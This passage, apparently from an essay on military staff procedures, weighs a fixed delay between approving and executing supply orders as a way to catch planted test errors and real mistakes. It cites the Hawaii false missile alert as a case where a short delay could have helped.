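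The last option is a fixed delay between approval and execution. If every supply order waits 30 minutes before it goes to the units, the tester can use that time to intercept a planted error, and the staff can use it to notice a real one. The delay must apply to every order of that kind, or officers will work out which ones were tests. It matters little for a convoy that leaves in six hours. But a rocket battery that moves soon after firing may be gone in 30 minutes, so commanders won't accept such a delay for moving targets. Where they can accept one, stopping a mistaken order before it goes out is far easier than correcting it afterward. In Hawaii, a two-minute delay would have given either of the other two officers time to ask why their colleague was sending a live alert.
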